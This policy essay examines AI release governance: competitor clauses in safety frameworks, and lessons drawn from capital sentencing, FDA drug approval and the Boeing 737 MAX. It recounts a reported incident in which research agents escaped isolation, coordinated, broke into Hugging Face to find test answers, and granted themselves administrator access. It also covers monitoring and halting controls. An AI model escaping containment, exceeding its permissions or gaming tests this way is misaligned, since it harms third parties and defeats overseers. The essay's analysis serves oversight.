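Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to rivals' models, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and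 Amazon published language about other models or tools in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. The timing suggests imitation, though Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks. Google DeepMind removed its broadest wording that September but kept narrower wording about protecting model weights from theft.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if:

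- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

A less prominent part of the framework also lets rivals influence ordinary releases. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could lower the standard OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing a change.

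Both provisions may soon change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### Anthropic's analysis and its promises about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to argue in a Risk Report that a model's marginal risk is low. If Anthropic relies even partly on that argument to go ahead despite a high risk across the industry, it must explain, among other things, how the comparison with rivals affected its assessment and what benefits come from continuing. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

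The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vote only if the argument plays "a major role", so Anthropic can avoid a vote by treating its role as minor, though it must still disclose the argument.

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and all of them push Anthropic towards more caution:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past its automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
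- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if Anthropic has even one careless competitor close behind. Anthropic would then lack a clear lead, and its rivals would not all be careful.

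GovAI describes the February rewrite as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals lagged. It now begins with looser ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two designs could lead to the same safeguards, but under the old policy Anthropic would have had to justify relaxing a protection, whereas now it can often leave out a stronger one without making an exception to its policy.

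### How each release becomes the next baseline

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have safeguards that let through 1% of attempts to misuse their models for hacking. Alder then rushes out a model that lets through 5%. Birch, which has a clause like OpenAI's, confirms this, announces an adjustment and relaxes its safeguards to let through 4%. Cedar considers only how much risk its model adds to that from models already available, and it decides that letting through 5% adds little because two weakly protected models are on the market. A year later Alder releases a stronger model that lets through 8% and can say that this is not far from normal, and Birch relaxes its safeguards again to let through 7%.

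Birch has been more protective than Alder since Alder's first lapse. Its promise to stay more protective limits how far it can lower its safeguards each time, but not how many times it can lower them. OpenAI's clause also does not require the company to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

Williams and colleagues point out that standards could also fall all at once if one company's lapse triggered several clauses together. A gradual decline is harder to notice. If a rule allowed each release to raise total risk by up to 5% above the current level, 20 releases at that limit would raise it to about 2.65 times the original level (1.05²⁰). A ceiling set at 20% above the original level would stop the fourth such release (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

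Other industries use fixed limits partly for this reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An operator cannot raise those limits by pointing to a more dangerous plant. European transport regulation compares systems with one another, but requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply that principle well, each new system can maintain the standard or raise it.

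In AI, this decline is still mostly a prediction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, but warned only that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

### Why a company might not want to act alone

The companies' argument has some force, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mainly inconvenience honest users if a hacker can get the same help from an unprotected rival model. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for reinforcement learning on its strongest models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Anthropic goes further and argues that one developer pausing alone could raise total risk by letting less careful developers set the pace.

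The effect of one developer's safeguards depends on how easily attackers can switch to a less protected rival model. If all of them would switch, the safeguards stop nobody. If three in ten would not, because they do not know about the rival model or it is slightly worse at the task, relaxing the safeguards helps those three. Some harms involve no switching. Williams and colleagues note that accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of people using poorly protected models, and that an attacker may be able to do more with two models together than with either alone. A rival's poorly monitored model also does not make a developer's own model less likely to sabotage the developer's research.

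The companies would also struggle to establish the facts, because a developer has to judge a rival's capabilities, the rival's safeguards, and the effect of relaxing its own. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in 2025, it was unsure whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Mistakes will weaken safeguards on balance, because a company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards may relax its own, while a company that makes the opposite mistake will leave its safeguards unchanged.

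The main disagreement is over whether rivals respond to restraint. In the argument about a lone pause, their behaviour is more or less fixed. But the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic hoped its first policy would start "a race to the top", and GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. GovAI also thinks an actual pause could have prompted action on the collective problem. However, publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a product, so rivals that copied the first might not copy the second. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November is a better test, but it is too recent to have produced a result.

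Disclosure and approval make the competitor clauses safer. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would let critics challenge its comparison, but also give other companies a precedent to cite. Anthropic's board and Trust can refuse approval, but they would rely largely on the executives' account of what competitors are doing.

### Comparisons that restrain and comparisons that excuse

Georgia's court could use comparison with similar cases to overturn a death sentence, but not to impose one. A release reviewer could likewise use comparison only to restrict a release. A developer that withheld one model and wants to release a similar one should have to explain why it decided differently. It should not be able to justify releasing a model that fails its own criterion by pointing to a rival's release. Anthropic's promises to match better protections restrict it in this way. Marginal-risk arguments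 give a developer more discretion, because the developer chooses the rival, estimates the difference in risk and decides whether that difference matters.

The right baseline also depends on what the reviewer is comparing. Reviewers should compare dangerous abilities with their level on a fixed date, because each model may be only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, and those increases add up. For safeguards, the developer's best earlier performance is a good minimum, and a developer that falls below it should have to explain why.

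Comparing a release with other models can weaken review standards over time, even if the comparison only decides how much review the release gets. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standardised tests for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below. This assigns scarce reviewers to the releases that add most to existing capabilities. But as closed models improve, an open model that would have needed a full audit in January may need only light checks in December, although it could do just as much damage to a hospital's network. Tying the tiers to fixed levels of ability would avoid this.

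A developer that keeps a competitor clause could limit it by having an outside evaluator make the comparison and by measuring total risk from a fixed date. The developer could also let any relaxation lapse after 90 days unless the evaluator confirms that the rival's safeguards are still weaker.

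## Where a release differs from a sentence

Georgia designed its procedure for jurors who had nothing to gain and who judged, once, a crime that had already happened. The prisoner had a lawyer, and judges reviewed the sentence before anyone carried it out. A decision to release an AI model usually lacks all of these features. Amending the procedure can make up for some of the differences, but others remain however carefully a company writes its rules.

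### Harm before anyone decides to release

An appeal before the execution comes in time, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. They were agents that carried out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions in May. One team noticed late that month, but the people who led the response to a server crash in early July did not know how far the agents had been cooperating. The company repaired the server, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its hacking tests.

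The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. They soon broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, but that the company found no sign they had altered public models or datasets. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they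 had found the answers.

OpenAI ran these tests to learn what its models could do and decide which safeguards a release would need, so it left off many of the protections that its public products have. The harm came from the kind of testing that a good release criterion requires. If a rule requires 1,000 hours of attempted hacking before a launch, a model might escape during those hours.

OpenAI restarted the hacking tests two days before it launched GPT-5.6 to the public. Government testers had examined the model before launch, but no outsider is known to have examined the restart. The company's written rules did not focus on it either. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models that reached the highest level, Critical. Its newer framework, written for California and the EU, covers models in internal use only "in some cases". The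 UK's AI Security Institute observed more generally in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

An obvious amendment would also require a signed finding before a dangerous test and before restarting one after a warning. A single page could list which monitors are running, who has tried to break the containment, and which earlier warnings remain unexplained. Listing the unexplained warnings might have brought the May observations to the people who handled the July crash. Listing the active monitors would have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company later concluded that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

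Another proposal, in annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), is that a developer register each new version of a powerful model with an auditor and then wait before staff use it for anything except safety testing. The wait would be ten days at first and perhaps eventually 90. This would catch some faults before a model started writing the company's code. But because safety testing is exempt, it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

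### A model that changes after approval

A jury's sentence is fixed once the foreman signs it, but a developer may keep training a model after release, connect it to new tools and let it work alongside other models. The system in use may therefore soon differ from the approved one.

After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using safely enough, was running without those protections when it played a smaller part in the July attack. An approval of "GPT-5.6" therefore means little unless it specifies the safeguards, tools and permissions as well as the model.

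Combinations of systems are harder to approve than single systems. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's servers went beyond its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. A test of the first agent alone might have shown it stopping when it should. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in a separate test, a model related to Astra found a digital key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

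An approval could list the changes that reopen it, such as a new tool, a higher spending limit or permission to work with other agents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI already has a similar written rule, under which it must revise its report on a model if further training or new connections raise the risk, and reconsider the report at least every six months. However, the company itself judges whether the risk has risen. A fixed list of changes would be easier to enforce, but it could cover only what the developer controls, and customers will build combinations that nobody at the company has anticipated.

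### Predicting instead of judging

Gregg's jurors had to decide whether he had killed two men for their money and car, while a developer has to predict what a very large number of strangers will do with a model. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports a finding about the past, but nobody can prove a prediction beyond a reasonable doubt.

Capital sentencing has used predictions too, with poor results. Texas asked its juries, among other questions, whether the defendant would probably commit more violence and remain a threat to society. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists got about two out of three long-term predictions of violence wrong. The Court let them continue to testify, trusting opposing lawyers and experts to expose the errors. *Deadly Speculation*, a 2004 report by the Texas Defender Service,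 followed 155 prisoners whom experts had called dangerous and found that about 5% later committed a serious assault. The Texas Defender Service represents condemned prisoners, and prison limits opportunities for violence, but the figure still suggests that jurors heard far too many confident predictions.

A developer can separate what a model did in a test, which a reviewer can check, from the forecast of what will happen after release. The developer should state the forecast in a form that events can contradict, such as that outsiders will find no more than two serious jailbreaks in the first 90 days. A third serious jailbreak would reopen the decision without anyone having to admit a mistake.

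Developers are also trying to improve the forecasts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among its methods. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a test that replays records of employees' work with a coding assistant to see how a new model tends to behave. But old records cannot show what people will attempt with an ability that no earlier model had, and 90 days without an incident are weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. The amendment works for common failures but leaves the worst ones largely to judgment.

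### Nobody speaks for the people at risk

Unlike a juror, who gains nothing from a death sentence, a developer earns money from a release. Outside review and a burden of proof on the developer reduce the effect of this conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses which experiments to run and which warnings to pursue.

An automatic review can start without a complaint, but nobody in it argues for the people at risk, as a lawyer does for a condemned prisoner, and that gap is harder to fill. Hugging Face had no chance to object to OpenAI's tests, and it reported the attack to the police before anyone told it whose models were responsible.

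American states face a milder version of this with electricity prices. The households that would pay higher bills are too many and too scattered to hire a lawyer, so many states pay a consumer advocate to argue for them before the commission that sets prices. A legislature could create an advocate with the right to see the record of an AI release and appeal the release. The advocate would have to guess how much risk the public would accept, and might object to nearly everything, but a reviewer would at least hear the other side.

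Such an advocate would need to know what happens inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving outside assessors continuous, employee-like access, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. The assessors would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and the models' alignment, all of which had weaknesses in July. The problem at OpenAI grew from the first message between agents to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months, so a quarterly report might have come too late, and the right to raise an urgent concern would have mattered more.

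### Criteria that go out of date

The U.S. Supreme Court did not address the word "vile" in Georgia's 1973 statute until *Godfrey*, seven years later. The delay was bad for the prisoners whom juries sentenced in the meantime, but the ruling was still useful because murder had not changed.

Knowledge about an AI model changes faster than knowledge about a criminal case. At first, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Less than four weeks later, it believed Astra had. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not set out the safeguards a model at that level would need, so the company had planned to update the framework before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. OpenAI was therefore choosing Astra's safeguards as it went along.

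Criteria could have an expiry date. If a developer could not release a powerful model under criteria more than six months old, it would have a commercial reason to keep them current. It would also have a reason to rush the review or weaken the wording, which makes it more important not to apply new wording to a model already in testing. An expiry date would solve most of the problems caused by rules that are slow to change, but it would not help with a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

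### Drug approval as a continuing decision

The FDA has long had to make drug approval decisions that rest on forecasts and need revising. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its plan and safety data, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To get approval to sell the drug, the company must supply "substantial evidence" that it works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a standard Congress wrote in 1962. In difficult cases a committee of outside experts discusses the evidence in public and votes, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

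After approval, the company must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days and carry out any studies the FDA required. It needs permission before a major change to how it makes the drug, must give 30 days' notice of a moderate change, and lists minor changes in an annual report. The FDA can withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing.

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, went through nearly all of this. The FDA approved it in 2011 under a faster procedure for serious conditions, based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of women given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. As a condition of early approval, the company had to run a second trial. It included 1,708 women, and the results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost as common with the drug (11.0%) as without it (11.5%).

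The FDA's advisers voted 9–7 that year to withdraw the drug. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in 2022. The advisers then voted 14–1 against keeping it on sale. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and about four years after the second trial had failed.

The condition attached to the approval worked, because without it there might never have been a second trial. But the FDA had to justify withdrawing the drug, so the company could keep selling it during the dispute. In late 2022 Congress made withdrawal simpler and let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval.

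A reviewer of AI releases could borrow from this system by reviewing dangerous experiments as well as launches, and by sorting updates into those that need permission, those that need notice and those that the developer only has to list. A conditional release should also specify a follow-up study and expire by a fixed date unless the study succeeds. Otherwise the developer could gain from delay, and a four-year dispute would outlast several generations of models.

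The kind of evidence used to judge a drug is harder to get for an AI model. The drug Makena stayed chemically the same, and researchers could count premature births in two similar groups of women. A general-purpose model has no single effect to measure and no fixed dose. For the gravest risks, such as help with a biological weapon, nobody would run a trial that could give a clear answer.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

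The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each American aircraft design against written safety standards. It has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. An FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading.

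During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move a control surface on the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Because the MAX was an updated version of an older aircraft, the rules focused the review on what had changed. The panel recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

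The House transportation committee's final report (2020) examined the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

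The FAA's later decision was arguably worse. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Delegation can work. The FAA has relied on it for decades, and US airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. Delegation also lets people who understand the design review it. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf, protected them from interference, and made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS.

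AI companies depend on the same kind of expertise. The METR staff inside Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives, because another organisation employs them and they can publish what they find. Staff on a company's internal safety committee are in a position more like that of Boeing's representatives. If a law gives such a committee official authority, the regulator should choose its members and talk to them without their managers present. A reviewer should also examine a "minor update" as part of the whole system, because a small increase in what a model may do without asking could matter as much as 1.9 degrees of tail movement did.

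### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI has started to treat release as the last of several decisions. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

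OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, that each review covers the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI will stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

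OpenAI's main protection changes as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, it adds more safety tests and a system card, as well as outside testers for its most capable models.

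This arrangement requires somebody to make and defend a decision long before launch. It would have covered the move from research to staff use, which the older approach could treat as routine. But the July attack happened entirely within the research stage, so a review before staff use would not have caught it. OpenAI's response at that stage is containment and speed. *Control Room* describes a central OpenAI system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

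People still have to make that decision. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either nobody classed this alert as one of the most severe, or the rule did not work. The rule is still a good one because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

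OpenAI also conducts the stage reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision at any stage, and the board's part-time Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Three internal reviews are better than one, but they could all miss the same problem.

### Regulating how a company manages risk

If the important decisions happen every week and the technology keeps changing, perhaps the law should regulate how a company manages risk instead of listing what it may release, as Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails*. This approach, called management-based regulation, requires a company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep people monitoring them, but leaves much of the detail to the company.

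Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules suit products that are similar to one another and whose failures are well understood. AI systems vary in design, training data and use, all of which change quickly, and regulators know less about a system than its developer does. A precise rule may therefore fail to achieve its purpose. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model can still discriminate by learning from postcodes, and the ban might stop a developer from checking whether it does. They accept fixed tests for narrow uses, such as a car's brakes.

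The Hugging Face attack partly supports them. OpenAI's worst failures were managerial. One team's observations did not reach the people who needed them, which no capability threshold would have fixed. But a fixed rule would have helped too. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule is a guardrail in their sense, and if it had existed in June, staff would probably have learned of the agents' activity before the attack.

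There is some evidence that management-based rules can work. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for preventing pollution. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 plants and found that plants under these rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. But factories could measure those releases in pounds, and an AI company has no comparable measure of how much catastrophic risk it has removed.

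California's SB 53 is already close to this model, since it makes a company write its own framework and follow it. Its weakness, which the 737 MAX exposed in aviation, is that a regulator relying on a company's own process sees only what the company reports. The paperwork can be excellent even when engineers have kept quiet about a problem, such as a ten-second delay in a simulator.

Inspectors can test the process directly instead of relying on paperwork. With the agreement of one senior executive, an inspector could plant harmless signs of an escape in a research system and time how long staff took to notice them, tell the right people and stop the work. A company with a flawless plan would fail if one team took six weeks to pass on the warning.
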